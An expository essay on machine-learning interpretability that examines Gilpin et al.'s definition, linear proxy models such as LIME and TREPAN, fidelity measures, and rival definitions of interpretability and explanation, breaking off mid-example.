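# Interpretability as comprehending what a model did: Gilpin et al.'s definition and linear proxy models

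## Opaque models and the simpler models used to explain them

Interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to make trained models understandable to people. In their survey *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin et al. (2018) loosely define it as "the science of comprehending what a model did (or might have done)". These models are usually far too large for anyone to follow. One common response is to leave the large model as it is and fit a much simpler model to its outputs, hoping that people can learn something about the large model by reading the simple one. The simple model is called a proxy model, or a "surrogate" in many papers. A linear proxy multiplies each input feature by a number and adds up the results.

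### What makes a model opaque

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns an output. For example, the Cleveland heart-disease data, a widely used set of 303 patient records, has 13 features for each patient, such as age and cholesterol level, and a model for these data uses them to classify the patient as having heart disease or not. The features of an image may be the colour values of its pixels, and those of a text may be which words occur in it. The function's output for a given set of features depends on its parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs come close to the known answers. Nobody chooses the parameters individually, and most of them have no meaning that anyone could state.

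Gilpin and colleagues report that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 5 × 10⁷ parameters and performs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations per image. A person who checked one operation every second, without sleep, would need a little over 300 years to follow the network through a single photograph. Even after checking every operation, that person would probably still be unable to explain why the output was "guitar".

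A model can be opaque because it is large or because access to it is restricted. A company may let customers send inputs to its model and receive outputs but keep the parameters private, so customers cannot inspect even a small model. The term "opaque model", or "black box", covers both cases.

Accurate test results are not enough reason to trust an opaque model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a case in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the answer that a medical model had to predict, in both the training and validation data. A model that relies on such a correlation can get an excellent test score and be useless for new patients. The fault would be hard to detect from the raw data and the predictions, but a list of the most influential features would reveal it immediately, with "patient ID" near the top.

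### Linear models and their weights

The standard example of a readable model is the linear one. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, write it as

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

where x₁ to xₘ are the features, β₁ to βₘ are their weights, and β₀ is a constant starting value. Take an invented model of monthly rents: 300 euros, plus 12 for each square metre, plus 80 if the flat has a balcony, minus 5 for each minute's walk to the station. A flat of 50 square metres with a balcony, ten minutes from the station, comes to 300 + 600 + 80 − 50 = 930 euros. Anyone can redo this sum, see what each feature contributed to it, and work out that the same flat without the balcony would come to 850.

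Even here, the size of a weight depends on the unit. A weight of 5 euros per minute becomes 300 euros per hour, although the station is no more important. To compare features, Palar and colleagues suggest rescaling them all to the same range before fitting the model. The model also adds the same 80 euros for a balcony to every flat that has one. If balconies are worth more on quiet streets, separate weights for "balcony" and "quiet street" cannot express this, because the effect depends on both features together, which is called an interaction. A modeller can add a term for it (the product of the two features, with its own weight), but 13 features already form 78 pairs.

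A weighted sum is readable only while it is short enough for a reader to keep the whole calculation in view, as with four terms. With a thousand terms of similar size, the reader can still inspect each weight, but no handful of them accounts for the output, and changing any one barely affects it. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that linear models are not always interpretable for this reason, since it is unreasonable to expect a user to comprehend a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly. They add that the features themselves must mean something to the reader. Many text classifiers work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, and a reader learns nothing from the weight on the 47th number of an embedding. Interpretability also depends on the audience. A specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while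 a layperson would do better with a few weighted features.

### Measuring how well one model follows another

Suppose that someone has fitted a linear model to the outputs of an opaque one. The usual number for how well the two match is R², which compares the proxy's errors with the errors of the laziest possible proxy, one that gives the opaque model's average output for every input. Write fᵢ for the opaque model's output on the i-th input, gᵢ for the proxy's output on the same input, and m for the average of all the fᵢ. Then

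R² = 1 − Σ(gᵢ − fᵢ)² / Σ(fᵢ − m)²

Suppose the opaque model gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four inputs, and the proxy gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The proxy's squared errors add up to 0.02. The model's average output is 0.5, and the squared distances of its outputs from that average add up to 0.20. R² is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.9, and the proxy is said to capture 90% of the variance in the model's outputs. A perfect match gives an R² of 1, a proxy that predicts no better than the average output gives 0, and a worse proxy gives a negative number.

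The R² formula here does not include the true answers, so a proxy can reach an R² of 1 even when the model it approximates is wrong about every patient. The value also holds only for the inputs used to compute it.

### Local and global, before and after, outside and inside

The choice of inputs matters because a model may behave differently on different inputs. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over its whole range of inputs, while a local explanation covers a single output and the inputs close to it. For a linear model there is no difference, since its weights are the same everywhere. But suppose a model's output is the square of one feature, x, where x runs evenly from −1 to 1. The best straight line through the whole range is flat, with a weight of 0 and an R² of 0, as though x did not matter. Close to x = 1, however, a line with a weight of 2 fits very well, and close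 to x = −1 the right weight is −2. Each of the three lines is correct for the inputs it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues make the general point that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

Some models are readable by design and serve as their own explanations, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a classification). A post hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. Every proxy is a post hoc explanation. Palar and colleagues observe that a single tree is readable but a forest that combines many trees is not. They also warn that a transparent formula does not guarantee comprehensible behaviour. The Lorenz system, for example, is a set of simple equations that produces dynamics people cannot grasp intuitively.

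Explanation methods also differ in the access they need to the model. Some need only queries, meaning that the investigator sends inputs to the model and records the outputs. Others need the model's internals. Gilpin and colleagues review one method of each kind for finding the important parts of an image. In the first, the investigator covers one patch of the image after another and runs the network each time to see how the output changes. In the second, the investigator uses the network's parameters to compute directly how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Christoph Molnar writes in the chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* of his online textbook that methods that work on any model cannot, by definition, use weights or other structural information. Because query methods don't need this information, they apply more generally and can compare models built very differently. However,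 they cannot distinguish two models that give the same outputs on every input tried, even if the models work differently inside.

### Where proxies come from

People have long read the weights of linear models. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace the roots of interpretable machine learning to regression modelling, more than 200 years ago. In ordinary regression, the weights describe data about the world, but engineers also commonly fit one model to the outputs of another. A simulation of the airflow around a wing can take hours or days for one shape, and a designer may want to try thousands. Engineers therefore run the simulation on a limited number of well-chosen shapes and fit a fast model, called an emulator, to the results.

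Engineers also use the term "surrogate models" for these emulators, which invites confusion. An emulator is built for speed and may be an unreadable neural network. In their survey of emulators, Palar and colleagues distinguish them from the readable proxies of explainable machine learning and complain that emulators often make the opacity worse. Both are made by choosing inputs, running the original model on them, recording its outputs, and fitting another model to the results.

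In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, two computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin, used this approach for the sake of readability in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their neural networks were tiny by present standards, with a single intermediate layer of at most 40 units, but they already considered what such networks learn to be usually incomprehensible. Many earlier extraction methods required a particular network design or training procedure. Others assumed that each unit acts as a simple on-off switch, and a method of this type in their previous work had typically produced rule sets far too complex to comprehend. Their new program, TREPAN, only needed to be able to query the trained network.

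TREPAN first replaces the true answer for each training example with the network's answer, so that the decision tree learns to imitate the network. It then grows the tree one question at a time, each time adding a question at the point where it estimates there is the most disagreement left to remove. The estimate is the fraction of inputs that reach that point multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network differ. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. If there are too few training examples, it generates more and has the network classify them. Because it draws the value of each feature separately, some generated examples may combine values that could not occur together. In the experiments, the tree could grow to at most 15 questions.

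On four data sets, Craven and Shavlik compared the extracted trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard program, had learned directly from the data. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network put in the same class.

| Data set | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of extracted tree | Fidelity of extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
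| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. So a tree can do better by imitating a network than by learning from the data alone. Fidelity is harder to interpret, because two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, even if neither imitates the other. If their errors were independent, a network and a tree with the accuracies in the table would agree on about 72% of the heart patients, so the measured fidelity of 94.1% is well above what accuracy alone would produce. For the promoters, they would agree on about 81%, and the measured fidelity of 85.7%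 is only slightly higher.

Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility problematic to measure, so they counted the questions and symbols in the trees instead of asking people to read them. The extracted trees did well by this measure. On the protein-coding data, they had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. Craven's doctoral thesis (1996) centres on this approach and treats extracting a comprehensible model as a learning task in itself.

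Twenty years later, Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a short weighted sum to a model's outputs near one input. Like TREPAN, LIME needs only queries, but it approximates the model only near that input rather than as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues limited it this way because explanations that are both readable and faithful everywhere remained, in their words, "a challenge for complex models". LIME was the main example of a linear proxy in Gilpin and colleagues' survey two years later.

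It was still unclear at that point what counts as comprehending a model and whether a simpler model can supply that understanding. Both questions are harder than fitting the simpler model. Fifteen questions in a tree, or six weighted words, are easier to read than ten billion operations, but a person can read them without understanding the network behind them. Palar and colleagues caution that a simple proxy for a strongly nonlinear model may oversimplify or misrepresent it. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares proxies with the toy models of the natural and social sciences. In science, a toy model and a full-scale model have a common target, some phenomenon in the world, whereas the target of a proxy is another model. Someone who understands a proxy perfectly may therefore still not understand the original. How much they know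 about the original depends on how closely the two models' outputs agree and on whether the original arrives at its outputs in a similar way.

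## What Gilpin and colleagues mean by interpretability

Gilpin and colleagues loosely define interpretability in the introduction to their survey and do not defend the definition. They describe interpretability again in the section on definitions, in terms that do not quite match. Whether a linear proxy counts as making a model interpretable depends on which description one uses and how one reads it.

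### The loose definition, phrase by phrase

Gilpin and colleagues define interpretability as "the science of comprehending what a model did (or might have done)". This makes interpretability a field of study, though elsewhere in the survey the word means a quality that an explanation or a system can have. "Science" also suggests agreed methods of measurement, which the field did not have in 2018, so the word was at least partly an aspiration. Gilpin and colleagues themselves complain in their abstract that nobody standardises explanations or assesses them systematically. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 conference papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three gave only anecdotal evidence for the method, and only one in five included an evaluation with users.

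Comprehending is something a person does, so an explanation can be true in every detail and still leave no one comprehending anything. The survey doesn't say what comprehension is, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) borrows an account from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, for whom understanding a phenomenon means having a working model of it in one's mind. One can run such a model to predict what will happen, so someone who can't say what a thermostat will do if the room cools by two degrees hasn't understood it, however satisfied they feel. Satisfaction is a bad guide to understanding because, as Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) recall in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, the psychologist Ellen Langer found in 1978 that people are content with "placebic" information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. "The model refused your loan because your application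 did not meet its criteria" would be an example.

The loose definition covers two readings of "what a model did" without distinguishing them: the output the model gave and the process that led to it. For example, one program might decide whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit, while another divides the number by two and checks for a remainder. The two programs did the same thing under the first reading but different things under the second. Querying them can't reveal the difference because their answers agree on every number, so a proxy fitted to the first program's answers is just as good a proxy for the second. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) gives the two readings separate names. Output-completeness concerns how much of the output an explanation accounts for, and reasoning-completeness is the degree to which the explanation describes the model's entire internal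 workings.

The words in brackets, "or might have done", extend the definition to cases that never occurred. In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) imagine an algorithm refusing someone a loan. The applicant may want to know whether earning $1,000 more a month would have changed the result. That question concerns an input the model never received, so the applicant cannot answer it from a record of the model's past outputs. The applicant needs a prediction, which anyone with access to the model can check by submitting the altered application.

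The bracketed "might have done" could also mean, much more weakly, what the model may have been doing as far as anyone knows. A plausible guess about the process would then count as interpretability. But Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations by how far they let people predict a system's behaviour, so the predictive reading fits the survey better.

### Interpretability and completeness

In their section on definitions, Gilpin and colleagues say the goal of interpretability is to describe a system's internals in a way people can understand. Whether a description succeeds depends on the user's cognition, knowledge and biases. It must be simple enough for that user and use vocabulary that is meaningful to them. Unlike the loose definition, this one can't be met by understanding only the system's outputs. A person who can predict every answer of the last-digit program, without knowing that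 it looks at the last digit, comprehends what it did in one sense of the loose definition but has no description of its internals.

Gilpin and colleagues pair interpretability with completeness, whose goal is to describe a system's operation accurately. They consider an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) uses "incompleteness" differently, to mean a gap in the formal statement of the problem that the model is meant to solve.

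Gilpin and colleagues place the internals under interpretability and test completeness by behaviour, which is a little odd, since one would expect accuracy about the internals to belong to completeness. A list of every possible input and the model's output for each would be perfectly complete by the anticipation test, although it would not describe the system's operation.

The term also combines two qualities that earlier research had kept apart. In a 2013 study of explanations for a recommender system, Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". According to the summary in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), participants understood the system most accurately when explanations were both sound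 and complete, but completeness helped them more than soundness did. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming the user.

The merger matters a good deal for proxies. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) proposes measuring soundness by comparing the explanation's outputs with the model's, and completeness by the share of all cases to which the explanation applies. In an invented example, a loan model handles 10,000 applications. One proxy covers only the 200 applications most similar to one that was refused, and it matches the model's answer for 198 of them. Its soundness is 99% and its completeness 2%. Another proxy covers all 10,000 and matches the model's answer for 8,000, so its soundness is 80% and its completeness 100%. If completeness is a count of situations anticipated, the broad proxy scores higher, with 8,000 against 198.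 But the narrow proxy, which is the kind LIME produces, would be more useful to the refused applicant. Gilpin and colleagues seem to notice the problem, since their section on evaluation says that a proxy's completeness should be judged locally, near the input it explains. But judging it locally measures soundness, and an explanation no longer scores higher for covering more situations.

### The trade-off

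Gilpin and colleagues think the main challenge for the field is that interpretability and completeness are difficult to achieve together. People have trouble reading the most accurate explanations, and the ones that are easiest to read often have little predictive power.

The trade-off between completeness and interpretability does not hold for every model. A short rent formula is fully described by its four numbers, which anyone can read. The trade-off arises only when the shortest accurate description of a model is too long for its reader to take in. That is very likely true of a network that performs ten billion operations per image, though the network could in principle have some simple regularity that nobody has found. Gilpin's lecture slides, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, list whether the trade-off is provable as an open question. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts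 of Behavior* (2022) cites earlier work for the view that explanations both completely faithful and human-readable are "likely an unreasonable goal", which is not a proof either.

If interpretability trades off against completeness, comparing explanation methods at a single level of detail can mislead. Suppose one method matches the model on 75% of cases with five weights and on 80% with fifty, while another matches it on 65% with five and on 95% with fifty. The first looks better at five weights, but a reader willing to study fifty would want the second. Gilpin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. They also want systems to offer users more detailed descriptions, even if these are somewhat harder to read. A designer could do this with decision trees. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human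 Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, describes fitting a tree 40 levels deep and then removing everything below the tenth level. A designer who keeps the deeper tree can show it to users who ask for more detail.

### Explainability

Gilpin and colleagues think interpretability alone is not enough, so they reserve "explainability" for interpretability together with completeness. An interpretable model is therefore not necessarily explainable. Many other writers use the two words interchangeably.

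The survey contains no threshold for either quality, so it is unclear how much of each is enough. One later attempt to make a similar idea precise is *Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023), in which explainability is a product:

E = I × C × U

Here I is the interpretability of the system, and C and U are the completeness and understandability of its explanations. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a zero in either makes the product zero, as it should if interpretability requires both. But multiplication also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. For the same system, completeness of 0.9 with understandability of 0.4 gives the same result as 0.6 and 0.6, though a regulator might reasonably accept one and reject the other.

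In the survey's introduction, completeness involves more than accurate description. Gilpin and colleagues want explanation mechanisms to be able to defend their actions, answer relevant questions and be audited. Even an accurate printed report cannot answer a follow-up question, so completeness in this sense requires a system that people can question. Gilpin (2020) continued in this direction in a doctoral thesis, *Anomaly detection through explanations*, which argues that complex machines need to be able to locate their own errors and act to limit the damage.

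The introduction also describes explainable models as able to summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust, or produce insights about the causes of decisions. Gilpin and colleagues can hardly mean that gaining trust is enough by itself, given what they later say about persuasion, although the "or" literally allows it.

### Three test cases

A first example of an explanation is a printout of every parameter and operation in an image classifier. With 5 × 10⁷ parameters, as in ResNet, and 500 numbers to a page, the parameters alone would fill 100,000 pages. Gilpin and colleagues say that such an explanation is always available for a self-contained program and is perfectly complete. It is clearly not interpretable, though. A reader could use it to predict an output only by doing ten billion calculations or typing the numbers into a computer, and either would amount to running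 the model again. The printout is therefore complete only for an ideal reader with unlimited time, whereas interpretability always depends on an actual person.

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, but the bank blames their low income, a simple explanation it chose because customers found it convincing. The applicant understands the explanation but can't use it to predict the model's decisions, and is refused a second time after getting a raise and reapplying.

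It makes more sense to treat interpretability as understandability alone, which is how Gilpin later used the word. For Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, an interpretable explanation is one that humans can understand, and for Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, interpretability depends on the audience and the task. In this sense the bank's story is fully interpretable even though it is false, which shows why interpretability is not enough. One could instead say that the story is not interpretable because it fails to describe the system's internals, but interpretability would then already include accuracy, and completeness would add much less to it.

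Researchers could arrive at such stories without meaning to deceive anyone. Herman points to studies in which users better understood and trusted models that matched their expectations. If users' ratings decide which explanation is best, an explanation that agrees with a user's mistaken idea of the model can be rated above a more accurate one. Journals and conferences then publish the winning methods, other researchers imitate them, and the bias grows. Herman calls an explanation persuasive if it gives up some fidelity to suit its audience, and says that limiting complexity is one of the most common ways to do this. By that standard, even an honest linear proxy cut to six words for readability is somewhat persuasive, so simplification alone does not make the bank's story objectionable.

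The last case is a proxy that predicts well but contains no information about the model's internals. Suppose a weighted sum of six features gives the same answer as the loan model on 98% of applications, including new ones not used to fit it. People can read it and use it to anticipate the model's behaviour. It is nearly complete by the 2018 anticipation test, and the survey says that a proxy can be evaluated by how closely it approximates the original. But the six weights would look the same whether the model was a forest of 500 decision trees or a neural network.

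Gilpin's later papers do not settle how to classify this proxy. In 2019, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues redefined "complete" as true to the model. Their example of an explanation that falls short is a simplified model, such as a linear one, fitted to connect inputs with outputs. They grant that the result is "a nice explanation" but deny that it is a true and complete representation of the model's internal concepts, representations and decisions. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues equate the completeness of the 2018 survey with faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation describes the underlying model. They suggest reporting faithfulness as a percentage of the time, such as "85% faithful". This percentage is easy to compute for outputs but hard to compute for internal processes. The six-weight proxy would score very well if the percentage counted matching outputs, but it would still fail the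 2019 definition.

### Explanations of processing, of representation, and by the system itself

Gilpin and colleagues sort explanation methods by what the methods explain. The table shows their classes and the evaluations they suggest for each. Salience maps, which the table lists under processing, highlight the parts of an input that most influence the output.

| Class | Question | Examples | Suggested evaluation |
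|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | Linear proxies, decision trees, extracted rules, salience maps | Completeness compared with the model, or on a substitute task |
| Representation | What information does the network contain? | Roles of layers, single units and combinations of units | Completeness on a substitute task; detecting biases |
| Explanation-producing systems | How can the network explain its own behaviour? | Attention, generated explanations | Human evaluation; detecting biases |

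An explanation of representation might show that one unit in an image classifier activates when the picture contains a certain texture. Gilpin labels such findings "complete, not interpretable" in the lecture slides. Calling them complete seems generous, because knowing what one unit detects rarely lets anyone predict the output. Explanation-producing systems are networks designed to be easier to explain. Some learn from large collections of human explanations to output a sentence beginning with "because". In one system the survey describes, the network generates its explanation only after making the decision.

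The survey likens an explanation of processing to a program's execution trace, a record of the steps the program took. The comparison does not work for a linear proxy, because whoever fits the proxy never sees the steps. The section on the taxonomy describes this class of explanation quite differently. Gilpin and colleagues write that some methods emulate the processing of the data to connect inputs with outputs, and that the resulting explanations are "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes". These methods provide some justification for a system's choices, which its operators can use to answer demands for explanation and to build trust.

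Gilpin et al. therefore place linear proxies in the class that explains processing, although they concede that explanations in this class do not represent the process. The contradiction disappears if "processing" means the relation between inputs and outputs, which a proxy does explain. But the word then means less than "execution trace" suggests. The ambiguity in "what a model did" also returns, because "processing" now refers to the output reading while suggesting the other one.

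Gilpin, Testart and colleagues later listed questions that each class of method cannot answer. For processing methods, one was "How could the output be changed?" This criticism applies to salience maps, which show the influential pixels but not what the model would output if someone changed them. It applies less well to linear proxies, which the 2019 list of processing methods omits. A loan applicant can put a higher income into the proxy's formula and compute the new result. That result can be wrong only where the proxy differs from the model, and anyone who can query the model can check it.

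### Four ways to evaluate an explanation

Gilpin and colleagues found four kinds of evaluation in the literature. The most direct is to compare a proxy's outputs with those of the original model. A salience map has no outputs to compare, so researchers test it on a substitute task. They cover the image one patch at a time and check whether the map highlights the patches that affected the output most. This brute-force test is slow, but it gives researchers a definite result to compare the map against.

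Another approach is to test whether an explanation can expose a biased model. In one experiment, researchers trained several versions of the same image classifier on pictures with the name of the class written across them. The written name was correct more often in some training sets than in others, so some networks relied on the text and others on the picture. Because the researchers could establish independently which networks relied on the text, they could check whether the explanation method identified the same ones.

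The remaining option is human evaluation. Researchers may test whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's outputs or spot its biases, or they may ask only whether the explanation seems reasonable. Gilpin and colleagues warn that a system that makes decisions by unreasonable rules can still produce a reasonable-sounding explanation if the explanation is unfaithful. Conversely, people may judge a faithful explanation of a bad decision to be a bad explanation. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues give the example of a cancer classifier whose salience map highlights the name of the hospital on the scan. The explanation correctly reveals a fault in the model, but judges who rated it for reasonableness would give it a low mark because of that fault.

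### Why linear proxies are attractive, and an ethical condition

Linear proxies avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can run them on an input and compare the output with the model's, without asking anyone's opinion. Their complexity is also easy to measure, for example by counting the nonzero weights in a LIME explanation. Gilpin and colleagues find the approach attractive because it gives a measurable relationship between complexity and faithfulness, which researchers can use to compare methods. Researchers can therefore plot the curve from interpretability to completeness for proxies.

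Each measurement captures only part of the quality it is meant to measure. A short list of weights may use features that mean nothing to the reader, and two models can produce the same outputs by different processes.

Gilpin and colleagues call it "fundamentally unethical" to win users' trust with a simplified account of a complex system, such as a proxy model, if those users cannot understand the account's limits. They consider it worse if somebody has optimised the explanation to hide the system's undesirable features. A user who relies on such an explanation may justifiably reach dangerous conclusions, so whoever presented it is at fault.

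The condition allows simplification. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, consider simplified models useful for teaching trained professionals to predict a complex system's decisions, and especially its possible failures, as long as everyone remembers that the models are approximations. A developer who uses LIME to look for faults, and who knows how LIME works, meets the condition easily. A bank that shows a LIME explanation to a customer has a harder task, because a disclaimer in small print would state the limitations without making them understandable. The customer would have to understand that the weights apply only to applications similar to their own, that the proxy sometimes disagrees with the model even there, and that the weights summarise the model's answers without recording how it reached them. *Explainability Fact Sheets* recommends presenting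 an explanation with the context in which it holds, so that users can judge how far to generalise it. This helps the customer see which applications the weights cover, but does less to convey that the weights are not steps in the model's reasoning.

Gilpin's later work is hard to reconcile with the condition. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues describe the ideal explanation for each audience, with high faithfulness for developers and regulators, medium for users, and "Low" for people affected by a decision, such as patients, whose explanations are meant to give them confidence. The people least able to detect an explanation's limits would therefore receive the least faithful one to make them feel confident, which is close to what Gilpin and colleagues condemn in their 2018 survey. In the later paper, they also warn against untrustworthy systems that people trust, and propose attaching a "nutrition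 label" to each explanation, with separate scores for faithfulness, accuracy, detail and interpretability. A patient who could read the label would know that the explanation had low faithfulness, but they do not test whether patients would understand that score any better than the explanation itself.

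## Other definitions of interpretability and explanation

Other researchers define interpretability as a property of a model, an activity, or a relation between a model and a particular person. Whether fitting a linear proxy makes an opaque model interpretable depends on the definition. Three cases from the discussion of Gilpin and colleagues help distinguish the definitions: the complete printout of a network, the bank's false but convincing story about income, and the six-weight proxy that matches a loan model on 98% of applications.

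### Presenting a model in understandable terms

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, an early version of *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) start from the dictionary meaning of "interpret". They define the interpretability of machine learning systems as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The ability is presumably the system's, but "explain" and "present" have no object, so it is unclear whether the system has to present its outputs, its calculations or something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that they have no formal definition of explanation, and they rely on experiments to make the idea precise.

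Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, while the researcher checks whether they make fewer errors than doctors given a human-written explanation. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change for the output to be different. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a measurable stand-in for quality, such as the number of nonzero weights, instead of human participants. (They call this stand-in a "proxy", a usage unrelated to proxy models.) They recommend it mainly for kinds of model already tested on people. Counting the weights of a linear proxy is therefore weak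 evidence that people can read it, unless someone has shown that people read short sums well.

Whether the bank's story passes depends on the task. Customers may well prefer it to a truthful but complicated account, but they will do badly at predicting the model's next decision from it. Nobody could finish any of these tasks with the printout. The six-weight proxy should do well on prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the evaluation should ideally ignore whether an explanation is the model itself or a post hoc account of a black box.

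In *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets*, Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini (2025) mention the loose definition from Gilpin and colleagues' survey, then credit Gilpin and colleagues with defining interpretability as the ability to explain or present "in terms understandable to a human being". That definition is Doshi-Velez and Kim's, with small changes to the wording. *Philosophy of science at sea*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Beisbart and Räz (2022), quotes Gilpin and colleagues' other description, which is about describing a system's internals. The misattribution matters for proxy models because a short weighted sum can present a model in understandable terms without describing its internals.

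### Transparency and models readable by design

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton concludes that interpretability is several ideas that need to be separated, "not a monolithic concept." He finds that researchers want it for different reasons and pursue it with unrelated techniques, often without saying what they mean by it. He mainly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which provides other useful information about a model.

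Lipton looks for transparency in the whole model, in its parts and in its training. The whole model is transparent if a person can go through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time, which he calls simulatability. (Other researchers use this word for how well people can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation, which may not require doing the model's calculations.) The parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Training is transparent if, for example, one can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Linear models meet the training criterion, but Lipton, like Ribeiro and colleagues, doesn't consider every linear model interpretable. One with many terms can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

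On this scheme, the printout contains all the information needed for simulatability, but nobody could work through it in a reasonable time. The six-weight proxy is transparent, but the loan model it approximates isn't, so the proxy is only a post hoc explanation of that model. Lipton doesn't dismiss such explanations, because any interpretability that human decisions have is also post hoc. Humans aren't transparent in any of his senses, and they may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another.

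Cynthia Rudin uses "interpretability" more strictly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) contrasts the "explainability of black boxes" with the "interpretability of models" and calls the term "explanation" misleading. For Rudin, an interpretable model is one designed so that people can read it directly, so interpretability is a property of the model that makes the decision. If a bank fits a six-weight proxy to a forest of 500 trees, the forest is unchanged and still decides who gets a loan, so it is no more interpretable than before. Rudin also argues that proxies must misdescribe their models, but by her definition even an accurate proxy would not make the forest interpretable.

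### Knowledge about the world

Scientists may care less about a model than about what they can learn from it about the data. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define interpretable machine learning as an activity, the use of models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". The published version of the paper, which Beisbart and Räz quote, also includes relationships "learned by the model". This addition matters if, for example, a proxy shows that a medical model relies on patients' ID numbers, which tells doctors something important about the model but nothing about the disease.

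Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. The third standard is relevance, which an interpretation has if it provides "insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". The model's errors and the interpretation's errors can add up. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 patients as ill or healthy, and a proxy agrees with the model on 95. The proxy could then be right about anywhere from 85 to 95 patients, depending on how many of its five disagreements are on patients the model classified correctly.

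Two of the test cases are easy to judge by these standards. The printout has perfect descriptive accuracy but no relevance to anyone, while the bank's story seems relevant to customers but has very poor descriptive accuracy. The six-weight proxy is harder to judge because "relationships learned" could mean the relation between inputs and outputs, which the proxy captures well, or the way the model stores and uses what it learned. Murdoch and colleagues count methods that extract information from a trained model as post hoc interpretability, so a proxy could qualify.

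Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call a model interpretable to the extent that people can understand, or at least "approximate", what happens inside it and how it arrives at an output. Explainability is the ability to connect this interpretation with existing knowledge in the relevant science. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had another value, because the formula would have the same form. Physicists can also interpret the formulas they use for the density of dark matter halos, since they know how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

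Gambhir and colleagues' definition covers linear proxies because it includes the word "approximate". They list LIME among their post hoc tools and compare it to a Taylor expansion, which replaces a complicated function with a simple one near a chosen point. This is a generous reading of "inner workings", because LIME approximates only the model's outputs. They are stricter about access, and hold that nobody can interpret an inaccessible model, however simple its mechanism. By that standard, a four-term rent formula would not be interpretable to tenants if the landlord kept it secret.

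### Agreement between a model and its user

Two recent proposals try to define interpretability mathematically. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue that existing definitions do not help anyone design an interpretable model. They call a function interpretable to a user if the function and the user reach the same results from the same inputs, a condition they name inference equivariance. Their definition involves the function m, the user's reasoning h, and a translation τ between the function's numbers and the user's words.

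Their example is a function that receives two numbers describing a picture of a zero or a one. The user translates the first number as the answer to "Is it a one?", the second as the answer to "Is it red?", and the function's output as the answer to "Is it even?". For a zero that is not red, both inputs are 0 and the function returns 1. There are now two routes from the inputs to an answer in words:

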